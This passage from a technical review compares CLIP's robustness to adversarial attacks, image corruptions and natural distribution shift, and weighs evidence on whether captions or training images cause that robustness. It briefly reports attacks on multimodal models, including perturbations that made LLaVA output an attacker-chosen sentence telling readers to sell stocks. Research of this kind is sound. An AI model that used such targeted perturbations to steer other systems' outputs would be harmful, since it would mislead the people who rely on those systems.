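| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PCAM | 52.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rows for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show both CLIP's resistance to natural shift and its collapse under attack. CLIP recognises 87.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, but a change of two steps per colour value reduces that to zero. The attacked figures come from 1,000 images per dataset, so the 0.1% for sketches is a single image that CLIP still classified correctly. For the renditions, zero correct out of 1,000 means, with 95% confidence, that CLIP would recognise fewer than about 0.3% of all of them under the same attack.

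PCAM consists of tissue images that either contain tumour cells or do not. A program that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time, and no attack could change that. CLIP's accuracy also starts near half, but it falls to zero under attack because its answers depend on the pixels, though not in a way that helps it find tumours.

Nie and colleagues attacked CLIP models with only ten steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 1/255. ViT-B/32's average accuracy on six general datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10, fell from 76.7% to 4.0%. The larger ViT-L/14 fell from 83.7% to 4.0%. On four fine-grained datasets (pets, flowers, food and cars), both models ended at 0.3%.

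*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for ViT-B/16 dataset by dataset. Under attack, the model's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 63.6% to 1.0%, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.9% to 0.0%. PCAM (7.4%) and STL-10 (4.8%) account for about three quarters of the remaining accuracy. PCAM has two classes and STL-10 has ten, so an attack has fewer wrong answers to aim for. The two papers come from the same laboratory and give identical figures for undefended CLIP, so they amount to one measurement.

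Even the remaining 4% may be an overestimate. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ViT-B/32 at the same 1/255 with their stronger method, it scored 0.0% on ImageNet and averaged 0.3% on their 13 other datasets. Four of those 13 are also among the six general datasets, and even if those four accounted for all the accuracy that was left, they would average only about 1%.

### Is CLIP more fragile than a standard model?

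Standard ImageNet models also fail at these budgets, and a comparison between scores near zero reveals little. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a model err on image $x$, with $d(x)=0$ if it errs already. Then

$$\mathrm{racc}_\varepsilon=\Pr\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big].$$

This curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls towards zero as the budget grows. Two models may both reach zero by 8/255 even if one reaches it at a tenth of the other's budget. In the RoZ results, iterative attacks at 8/255 left the standard ViT-B/16 with 0.5% to 0.7% accuracy and the CLIP ViT-B/16 with 0%, a difference of five to seven images in 1,000.

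It is more informative to estimate $d(x)$ itself. DeepFool, one of the attacks in RoZ, does this by treating the classifier as linear near the image. The distance to the point where class $k$ overtakes the true class is then approximately

$$\frac{z_y-z_k}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\rVert_1},$$

where the bottom line adds up the absolute slopes over all colour values. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest such point and repeats until the label changes. The temperature cancels here too, so the small cosine gaps between CLIP's classes (0.03 for the tortoise and the sea turtle) do not by themselves make it fragile. What counts is how fast a gap closes as the pixels change.

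Wang and colleagues report the median distance over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table below, one unit is a single step out of 255.

| Architecture | Standard model | CLIP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 10 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4 |

By this measure CLIP is four to ten times as fragile, and its best encoder in the table does worse than the standard ResNet-50. Changes of a quarter of a step disappear when an image is saved with whole-number pixel values, so they work only for an attacker who can feed values directly into the network.

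CLIP's lower ordinary accuracy probably explains some of its apparent fragility, but not most of it. If the median includes pictures that a model misclassifies without any attack, it is the perturbation budget at which robust accuracy drops to 50%. The standard ViT-B/16 starts at 84.2% and can lose 34 points before reaching 50%, whereas CLIP starts at 66.9% and can lose only 17. If the distances for correctly classified pictures were spread evenly from zero to the same maximum for both models, the medians would still differ by a factor of 1.6, or 2.1 for the ResNet-50 pair. The observed ratios are larger, at 4 and 10 respectively.

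RoZ also includes attackers who cannot see the model's weights. A black-box attack estimates the gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of the image and comparing the output probabilities. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another network, here a ResNet-152, and applies it unchanged to the target model. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent at 8/255 for one attack of each kind.

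| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Weights known | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Black-box | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Transfer | 47.9 | 52.3 | 79.3 | 62.6 |

The black-box results agree with the DeepFool distances. The standard ViT-B/16 kept about 90% of its accuracy and the CLIP version 64%. The standard ResNet-50 kept 76% and the CLIP version 51%. CLIP's remaining 42.8% accuracy reflects the weakness of trial-and-error search rather than robustness, since attacks that use the weights reduce it to zero at the same budget.

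Under transfer attacks, by contrast, both ViT-B/16 models kept about 94% of their accuracy, and the CLIP ResNet-50 scored higher than the standard one despite starting 16 points behind. But a transfer attack works well only when the target has similar weaknesses to the network that produced the perturbations. That network was a ResNet-152, which is closely related to the standard ResNet-50. CLIP's advantage probably comes from being a different kind of model. This would help if an attacker guessed wrong about the target, but an attacker who knew it was CLIP could download the model and attack it directly.

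On CIFAR-10, whether CLIP or the standard model better withstands black-box attacks depends on the architecture. The standard ResNet-50 kept 1.1% and the CLIP ResNet-50 17.7%, while the standard ViT-B/32 kept 87.3% and the CLIP version 61.1%. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP is more vulnerable under black-box and transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, but their own black-box results show the opposite for the ResNets. The standard models in this test are ImageNet networks with a new linear classifier on top, not ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

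On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 scored 91% under three gradient attacks at 8/255 but 0% under DeepFool at the same budget. DeepFool's median distance was 0.0026, less than a tenth of 8/255, so at least half of the pictures have an adversarial version well within the budget. The three gradient attacks failed to find these versions, so any average that includes the 91% overstates the standard model's robustness.

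Even on an undefended model, the choice of attack can change the measured accuracy by a few points. *Backdoor as Probe* attacked the same CLIP model with ten steps at 1/255 and changed only the loss. When the attack also had to evade a detector, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.0% to as much as 2.6%. That increase is larger than the difference between CLIP and a standard model at 8/255.

The number of steps matters too, especially when the attacker wants one exact result. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to try to make LLaVA produce a given sentence, such as a warning to sell one's stocks. At 2/255, they succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in every case with 10,000. At 4/255, 500 steps were always enough.

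Numerical precision is a less obvious source of error. Suppose the right description's cosine similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than that of its only close rival. At a temperature of 0.01, the right class has a probability of 0.99995. Numbers stored in 16 bits have no value between about 0.9995 and 1, so this probability rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that pushes away from the right class disappears. Schlarmann and colleagues say that attacks in 32-bit precision are stronger but need more computation, so they ran 16-bit attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo first, then repeated the attack in 32 bits on the images where those had failed.

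The RoZ distances and black-box results make it likely that CLIP is more fragile than standard models on ImageNet. A cleaner test would use only images that both CLIP and a standard model classify correctly, run the same strong attack on both, and compare their full accuracy curves for budgets below 1/255, where neither model's accuracy has reached zero.

### Random noise, blur and other corruptions

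Ordinary image corruption falls between natural distribution shift and adversarial perturbation. Like an adversarial perturbation, it changes the pixels of an existing picture, but it isn't chosen to fool a particular model. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

In RoZ, CLIP shows no advantage on corrupted images. Averaged over all corruptions, the CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 43.9% and the standard one 60.1%. The ResNet-50 versions scored 26.7% and 39.2%. Across four architectures and 15 corruptions, CLIP was more accurate in only one of 60 comparisons (snow, with ViT-B/32). CLIP starts from a lower ordinary accuracy, but even allowing for that, Wang and colleagues found that its effective robustness on these tests was only comparable to that of standard models. On renditions, by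 contrast, the CLIP ResNet-50 beats the standard one by 25 points despite its lower ordinary accuracy.

In the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 comparisons, CLIP kept less of its ordinary accuracy than the standard model when fine detail changed, but more when the whole scene turned pale. Under JPEG compression, the standard ResNet-50 kept 70% of its ordinary accuracy and CLIP kept 54%. Under glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, the standard model kept 35% and CLIP kept 25%. In fog and at low contrast, CLIP kept slightly more than the standard model. The same pattern holds for ViT-B/16.

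RoZ found a similar weakness with changes too small to obscure what is in the image. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a short sequence of frames that differ by a little noise, brightness or rotation, and measures how often the predicted class flips from one frame to the next. Scores are scaled so that AlexNet, the 2012 network, gets 100. The standard ResNet-50 scored 57.9 and the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 113.7, so CLIP's prediction flipped about twice as often as the standard model's and more often than AlexNet's. For ViT-B/16, the standard model scored 33.2 and the CLIP model 64.9. Zero-shot CLIP was never trained to separate these 1,000 classes, so its top classes are probably nearly tied more often, and a small change can then flip the prediction.

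CLIP's accuracy on paintings does not carry over to photographs that a computer has repainted. Stylized ImageNet keeps the outlines of each photograph and replaces its textures with those of a painting. The standard ResNet-50 labelled 20.2% of these pictures correctly, while CLIP's version labelled 12.7% correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained few such artificial images.

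Random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same size. Nie and colleagues compared the image vectors of 1,000 ImageNet pictures before and after filtering out fine detail. As the filter grew stronger, the vectors of pictures with random noise of up to 4/255 changed gradually, almost exactly as those of clean pictures did. The vectors of pictures attacked at only 1/255 changed abruptly. CLIP therefore tolerates random noise four times as large as an attack that defeats it, so its losses on ImageNet-C come from corruptions that are plainly visible.

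Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models (32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet) with 127 other ImageNet models. They used labels that record what is unusual about each ImageNet validation photograph. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including objects of unusual size, colour, shape or texture. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on unusual backgrounds.

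These factors are properties of unmodified photographs, so the comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the RoZ results on noise and blur. It does show that CLIP's advantage is uneven even on such photographs and depends on the training data. Among models with equal overall accuracy, those trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's own collection did better on unusual poses and backgrounds.

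## Whether captions or images cause the natural robustness

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet model in several ways. It was trained on different images and far more of them, using captions and a contrastive loss instead of class labels and a classification loss. At test time, it compares each image with written descriptions. Any of these differences could explain why it recognises objects in paintings and sketches so much better. The captions were an obvious candidate because models trained on images and text together were the first to make large gains on the shifted test sets.

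Alex Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They concluded instead that the training images account for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness, and that captions add nothing when the images stay the same. Later work, including image-only models trained on billions of images, largely supports the first claim, but the second is less certain.

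### Eliminating the other causes

Fang and colleagues argue by elimination:

1. CLIP's effective robustness comes from one or more of five things: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the captions used in training, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.
2. More training pictures from the same source do not raise effective robustness.
3. Prompts do not raise it.
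4. A contrastive loss does not raise it.
5. Captions do not raise it above what class labels achieve on the same pictures.
6. Different pictures do raise it, even with very little language.

Architecture is not on the list because CLIP's developers had already found that it made little difference.

For the second premise, Fang and colleagues relied on an earlier finding instead of running a new experiment. Taori, Miller and their co-workers had found that changing the amount of training data moves a model along the baseline, not off it. The 400 million pairs still affect CLIP's accuracy.

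The prompt test covered over a hundred variants on a trained CLIP model. The prompts used the developers' templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words, with up to 80 templates and up to four synonyms per class. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model much less accurate on ImageNet. Mixing random guesses into the model's predictions produced the same rise.

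A contrastive loss does not require captions. In SimCLR, an image-only method, a matching pair is two copies of the same picture, cropped or recoloured differently, and the network learns to give them similar vectors. Fang and colleagues evaluated networks pretrained on ImageNet with a later version of SimCLR and two related methods, and found little or no effective robustness. *DINOv2* (2023) reports similar results for DINO, another method that learns from altered copies. Trained only on ImageNet, DINO reached 37.0% on ImageNet-R and 25.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-101 that CLIP's developers used for comparison. An OpenCLIP model trained on two billion LAION pictures reached 87.8% and 66.4%.

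### Captions and labels on the same pictures

Testing the fifth premise requires pictures with both class labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags are often still online. Fang and colleagues used the web addresses in a 2011 release of ImageNet to find this text for 463,622 of the 1.28 million training pictures. They call the result ImageNet-Captions. For example, one picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the pictures, the class name appears somewhere in the text.

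Fang and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder twice, once on the captions with CLIP's loss and once on the class labels. Training on labels gave much higher accuracy, so the two full-size runs are hard to compare. But they also trained networks on random fractions of the labelled pictures, and one of these was less accurate than the caption-trained network while another was more accurate. Figures are accuracy in percent.

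| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

Interpolating between the 30% and 40% rows, a label-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained one would score about 25.3% on ImageNetV2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption-trained network is about a point behind on three sets and two points ahead on the fourth. It shows no gain on the renditions or sketches, where a gain should appear if captions made a network robust to changes of style.

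Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, and trained only a new image encoder to match it. Accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet, 15.5% on ImageNet-R and 5.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. By the same interpolation, a label-trained network with 38.3% on ImageNet would score about 15.2% and 6.2% on the other two. The better text encoder therefore raised accuracy without making the model more robust than a label-trained network of equal ImageNet accuracy.

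The original Flickr text made ImageNet's classes harder to learn. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a [class name]", the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP-style training rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, slightly above that of ordinary label training. Accuracy on renditions remained low, at 17.4%.

### Web pictures with almost no language

Testing the sixth premise requires the reverse experiment, with varied web images and as little text as possible. In the slides for their conference talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang and colleagues arrange the study as a two-by-two grid of ImageNet or YFCC images, each with or without language. Standard ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M already existed, so they had to fill in the other two cells, one of them with ImageNet-Captions.

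For the other model, they started from a ViT-B/16 trained with SimCLR on the 15 million YFCC pictures, without any text. They then searched the pictures' titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If the text named exactly one class, they used that class as the picture's label, and they discarded all other pictures. This left 1,694,125 labelled pictures, or 11.4% of the collection, covering 953 of the 1,000 classes. They then trained the network on these labels for a single pass.

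| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

CLIP scores 2.2 points higher than the other model on ImageNet and 1.1 points higher under shift. Both keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, so there is no sign that CLIP's captions made it more robust. Pretraining on images was still essential, since a network trained only on the matched labels reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet. The labels were very uneven, with one image in the smallest class and 280,351 in the largest, and sampling every class at the same rate raised accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%.

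Switching to YFCC pictures raised average accuracy on the shifted test sets by around five points or more, although part of that gain could come from the different architecture. The label-trained YFCC network averaged 18.8%. Interpolating again in the ImageNet-Captions results suggests that a label-trained ResNet-50 with 35.7% on ImageNet would average about 14% over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, or 12% if ImageNet-A is included.

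### Weak points in the argument

Testing causes one at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. For example, captions might help a network learn that a cartoon and a photograph both show a tortoise, but only if the training set contains cartoons. ImageNet-Captions has few, so experiments on it cannot rule out this effect. The YFCC experiment is better evidence here because its images are more varied.

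The label-trained YFCC network still relied on language, because its labels came from a text search for class names such as "church" in the captions people had written for their pictures. With only these class names as labels, it became as robust as CLIP, so a network does not need to learn from whole sentences or have a text encoder to reach that robustness.

Captions also affect which pictures researchers can collect. A labelled dataset needs annotators who agree on a list of classes, and ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out drawings. Web users add text to all kinds of pictures for their own reasons. Fang and colleagues credit language with this indirect effect, since it makes training on varied pictures practical.

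The most serious weakness of these comparisons is that all the networks trained for them are poor classifiers. Accuracy of 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch leaves little room for one method to beat another, and the trend lines of different groups of models converge as accuracy falls. Even at this level, the experiments detected a five-point effect from changing the images, but they could have missed a smaller effect of captions or one that appears only in better models.

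### Matched labels against the contrastive loss

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, warn against extending trends from weak models to strong ones when the models use different losses. They compared CLIP's loss with ordinary classification, again taking labels from class names in the captions. The label-trained networks were sometimes more robust than CLIP models when trained on pictures from LAION or CC-12M, another web collection, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

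To compare more accurate classifiers, Feuer and colleagues reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes. The table below gives scores as percentages. The ordinary test is the ImageNet validation set for those classes, and the shifted score is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Training pictures | CLIP loss, ordinary | CLIP loss, shifted | Labels, ordinary | Labels, shifted |
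|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 124,000 | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION, 713,000 | 53.0 | 29.6 | 83.3 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet and YFCC, 4.1 million | 69.8 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 |
| YFCC, 14.8 million | 75.1 | 42.7 | – | – |
| LAION, 13.7 million | 74.1 | 52.3 | – | – |
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million | 90.0 | 70.7 | – | – |

Adding OpenImages and LAION pictures to ImageNet raised the label-trained network's accuracy under distribution shift by 21 points and its accuracy without shift by only 3. That network, trained on fewer than a million pictures, also beat a CLIP model trained on nearly 14 million. These results strongly support the view that pictures matter more than captions, and they come from classifiers with over 80% accuracy. However, LAION's makers used an existing CLIP model to discard pictures that didn't fit their captions, so the label-trained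 network benefited indirectly from language supervision.

With 4.1 million pictures from ImageNet and YFCC, the ranking reverses. Most of the YFCC pictures belonged to classes outside the 100 in the test, and these pictures helped the CLIP model but harmed the label-trained one. Labels taken from captions can also be very noisy. On OpenImages, even the best matching method labeled fewer than 10% of the pictures correctly, and a network trained on those labels learned nothing, while a CLIP model reached 20% accuracy. Label noise may explain why Fang and colleagues' network came so close to CLIP on YFCC when Feuer and colleagues' did not, because Fang's network had already learned from all 15 million pictures before it saw any of the noisy labels.

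Captions can improve robustness simply by helping to select the training pictures. Feuer and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 2 million random YFCC pictures and got 11.9% accuracy on the full ImageNet test and 5.4% under shift. Training on 2.2 million pictures whose captions contained a class name raised these to 16.7% and 10.8%. Accuracy under shift doubled with the same loss function and nearly the same number of pictures. Training on labels instead of captions for the selected pictures gave 15.1% and 8.4%, so on YFCC the full captions still had an advantage.

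Feuer and colleagues also removed every word from the ImageNet captions except those in a class name or the prompt. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% on ordinary images and from 21.7% to 17.7% on shifted ones, which is nearly the same proportion. The extra words therefore improved accuracy in general, with no special benefit under shift.

### The quality of the captions

If captions carry useful detail, their quality should matter. Flickr captions are often poor because people seldom describe what their photographs show. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR using the same pictures, ResNet-50 architecture, cropping and recolouring. They trained linear classifiers on the models' image vectors for each of 12 other datasets and averaged the accuracy.

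Trained on COCO, a set of about 120,000 pictures with careful captions written by paid workers, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Each picture has five captions, and CLIP rose to 61.3% when it was trained on a random one of the five each time instead of always the same one. With 100,000 YFCC pictures and their original text, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. Santurkar and colleagues then used a captioning model to write new captions for the same YFCC pictures. One new caption per picture raised CLIP to 54.8%, and five raised it to 58.8%.

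A large enough dataset could make up for low-quality captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at around 500,000 YFCC images, and SimCLR did not catch up when given more. ImageNet-Captions has 463,622 images with the same kind of Flickr text, so that experiment may have used too few captions, of too low a quality, for them to help. The YFCC comparison does not have this problem because it used 15 million images, far more than the number at which CLIP overtook SimCLR.

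Santurkar and colleagues measured how well the image vectors work on new tasks, using new labelled examples for each task. Their results do not contradict those of Fang and colleagues, because captions can produce better image vectors while leaving a model on the same line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, also found that more descriptive text improved CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. They studied a different kind of robustness, which is how little a model favours classes that are common in its training data. Part of CLIP's advantage in this respect came from training on batches that each contain only some of the classes. Networks trained on labels showed similarly little bias toward common classes when each training step used only a random subset of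 the 1,000 classes.

### A theoretical case for captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) disagree with Fang and colleagues. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, they prove for a simplified model that the contrastive loss and detailed captions can each add robustness when the images stay the same.

Suppose a network has to tell cows ($y=1$) from another animal ($y=-1$). One feature, $z_{\text{core}}$, measures how cow-like the animal looks. It equals $y$ plus random variation with variance $\sigma^2$, because cows differ in shape and colour. The other feature, $z_{\text{spu}}$, represents the background and is about $1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, with very little variation. The background matches the animal with probability $p$ close to 1 in training, but is random in the test.

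With linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the score of a picture for class $y'$ is approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y'z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,y'z_{\text{spu}}.$$

The term $\sigma^2$ appears because the loss also separates each cow picture from the captions of other cows. To do that, the encoders must represent how one cow differs from another, which puts more weight on the animal. Telling cows apart does not lower the loss of a classifier trained on labels.

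When $\sigma^2=1$ and $p$ is almost 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. A cow on sand is classified correctly if $2z_{\text{core}}-1$ is positive, so $z_{\text{core}}$ must exceed 0.5, as it does for 69% of cows. Xue and colleagues show that the label-trained classifier gives the background over 1.5 times the weight of the animal. $z_{\text{core}}$ must then exceed 1.5, as it does for fewer than a third of cows. The label-trained classifier is still more accurate on data like its training set, at 99.4% against 93.9%.

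The advantage depends on what the captions mention. If every caption says only "cow", the $\sigma^2$ term disappears, both weights are about 1, and accuracy for cows on sand drops to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference. Xue and colleagues confirmed both predictions with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using lists of numbers as artificial captions.

In a second proposed mechanism, captions let the network learn about one class from pictures of another. Most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves. If the caption of a wolf picture mentions the bare tree behind the animal, the network can learn that trees need not be green. A classifier trained on labels gets only the label "wolf" for that picture. In the simplified model, this mechanism works only if captions mention such details often enough.

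The mechanisms are plausible, but the experiments on real pictures provide little evidence of how much they matter in CLIP. For their main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, so both the contrastive and the label-trained version started from features that CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The two versions were about equally accurate on the shifted sets. Xue and colleagues count the contrastive version as more robust only because it was less accurate on COCO's validation pictures, which served as the ordinary test. In one further test, they trained whole encoders from scratch on COCO. Removing the part of the loss that separates pictures of the same class from each other's captions lowered robustness, as the theory predicts, but COCO is tiny compared with CLIP's training set.

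Language can also be used in training without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding a frozen language model to ordinary label training made image vectors more similar across visual domains. This does not necessarily improve accuracy, because vectors for images of different objects could also become more similar.

### Image-only models trained on web pictures

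If captions are unnecessary for robustness, a model that learns from web images alone should be about as robust as CLIP. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, using the same ViT-B/16 architecture and number of epochs. Since DINO has no text encoder, they fitted a linear classifier to each model's image vectors. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, so both lost about 13 points.

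That near-perfect tie is on ImageNetV2, a very mild shift that cannot show whether captions help with drawings. Other results from Liu and colleagues suggest that they might. In pairs of images on which the models disagreed strongly, CLIP tended to group images of the same object despite differences in style, while DINO grouped images with similar colours and styles. CLIP was also 21 points better at identifying car models.

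In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image-only models, called Web-DINO, with up to 7 billion parameters on two billion pictures from MetaCLIP, an open collection of captioned web pictures. For comparison, they trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same pictures with their captions. Their main test was answering questions about images, and the image-only models outperformed CLIP on average at 5 billion parameters and above.

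How well a model reads text in pictures depends heavily on which pictures it was trained on, even though this skill seems to require language supervision. A 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 26.8% on questions about charts and written text, while the matching CLIP model scored 36.1%. When Web-DINO was trained only on the 1.3% of pictures that contained charts, tables or documents, it scored 40.4%.

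*DINOv3* (2025) reports results on renditions and sketches for Web-DINO and its own 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on images alone. SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and EVA-CLIP are large successors of CLIP trained on captioned images. ViT-22B is a Google model trained on billions of images with class labels. Every score comes from a linear classifier trained on ImageNet on top of the frozen network.

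| Model | Supervision | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | none | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | none | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| DINOv3 | none | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | captions | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
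| ViT-22B | labels | 89.5 | 94.3 | – | 74.3 |

DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels, comes within about a point of the best caption-trained models on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and it beats EVA-CLIP by six points on one and seven on the other. ViT-22B, which learned from labels, has the highest score on ImageNet-R, although its test procedure was slightly different. So at this scale a model can learn to recognise renditions very well with captions, labels or neither.

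Web-DINO's results are lower but may be more informative, because it was trained on the same kind of images as CLIP models. In the RoZ benchmark, it is only 1.7 points better than the standard ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, but about 25 points better on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The larger gains can't come from captions, because Web-DINO was trained without any.

Comparing Web-DINO with OpenAI's CLIP does not rule out some effect of language. Web-DINO and CLIP with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but Web-DINO is nearly 9 points less accurate on ImageNet-R and almost 7 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. Web-DINO is also a far larger network trained on a different collection of images, so neither gap can be attributed to captions alone. The fairest comparison would be with one of the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same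 two billion images as Web-DINO, but the table does not include one.

MetaCLIP's pictures all come with captions, so text still influenced which pictures Web-DINO saw. DINOv3's training set depended much less on text. Its developers grouped about 17 billion public Instagram pictures by visual similarity, using DINOv2, and drew a balanced sample of 1.7 billion. They added pictures resembling those in existing research datasets, and ImageNet itself, which made up a tenth of the training batches. *DINOv3* also reports shorter trial runs in which training on the unsorted pictures gave 70.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, and training on the final mixture gave 72.8%. Most of the accuracy on ObjectNet therefore did not depend on careful selection.

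All of these comparisons put a classifier trained on ImageNet labels on top of the image encoder, which removes some of CLIP's effective robustness. They test whether captions are necessary for robust image vectors, not whether an image-only model could match zero-shot CLIP. An image-only model cannot classify from written descriptions until someone connects it to text. Fang and colleagues came closest to a fair test against zero-shot CLIP, because their YFCC network took its labels from captions and never trained on ImageNet, but it classified only 35.7% of ImageNet images correctly.

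## What the training images contribute

Networks trained on web images recognise drawings far better than standard ImageNet models do, whether or not their training includes captions. LAION and similar collections could produce this effect in several ways. They might contain the test images themselves, or very similar ones, such as other pencil drawings of a tortoise seen from the side. Or they might contain only drawings of other things in the same style, such as snails and teapots.

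If CLIP recognises a drawn tortoise because it trained on the same drawing, its score on ImageNet-Sketch measures memorisation. If it can recognise the tortoise after training only on drawings of other things, it has learned something about drawings that carries over to new objects, but it still hasn't been tested on an unfamiliar style.

### Duplicates of the test images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for near-duplicates of images in six test sets. It compared images by the cosine similarity of their vectors in a CLIP model, which is high when two images share both content and style. It found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R (1%), and none of the images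 in ObjectNet. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of only 18 of the sketches, but it contains near-duplicates of 1,336 ImageNet validation images, compared with 70 for LAION-400M.

Duplicates explain very little of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. A CLIP model trained on LAION labelled up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of the sketches least like anything in LAION. Even if duplication caused that whole difference, it would raise the average accuracy by only about one point, because 3.1% of the sketches were duplicated.

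Between these extremes, accuracy rose steadily with a sketch's similarity to its nearest LAION image. This does not prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a tortoise resembles many images on the web and is also easy to recognise. Finding the cause requires removing the similar images and training again.

### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed redundant images from LAION, leaving about 200 million. They then deleted 50, 100 or 150 million more, starting with those most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, and trained a new CLIP model each time. Accuracy on sketches fell much faster than when they deleted images at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar images barely lowered it. In a related test, a model trained on 100 million images chosen for their similarity to the six test sets averaged 50.7% accuracy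 on those sets, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on all of LAION-400M.

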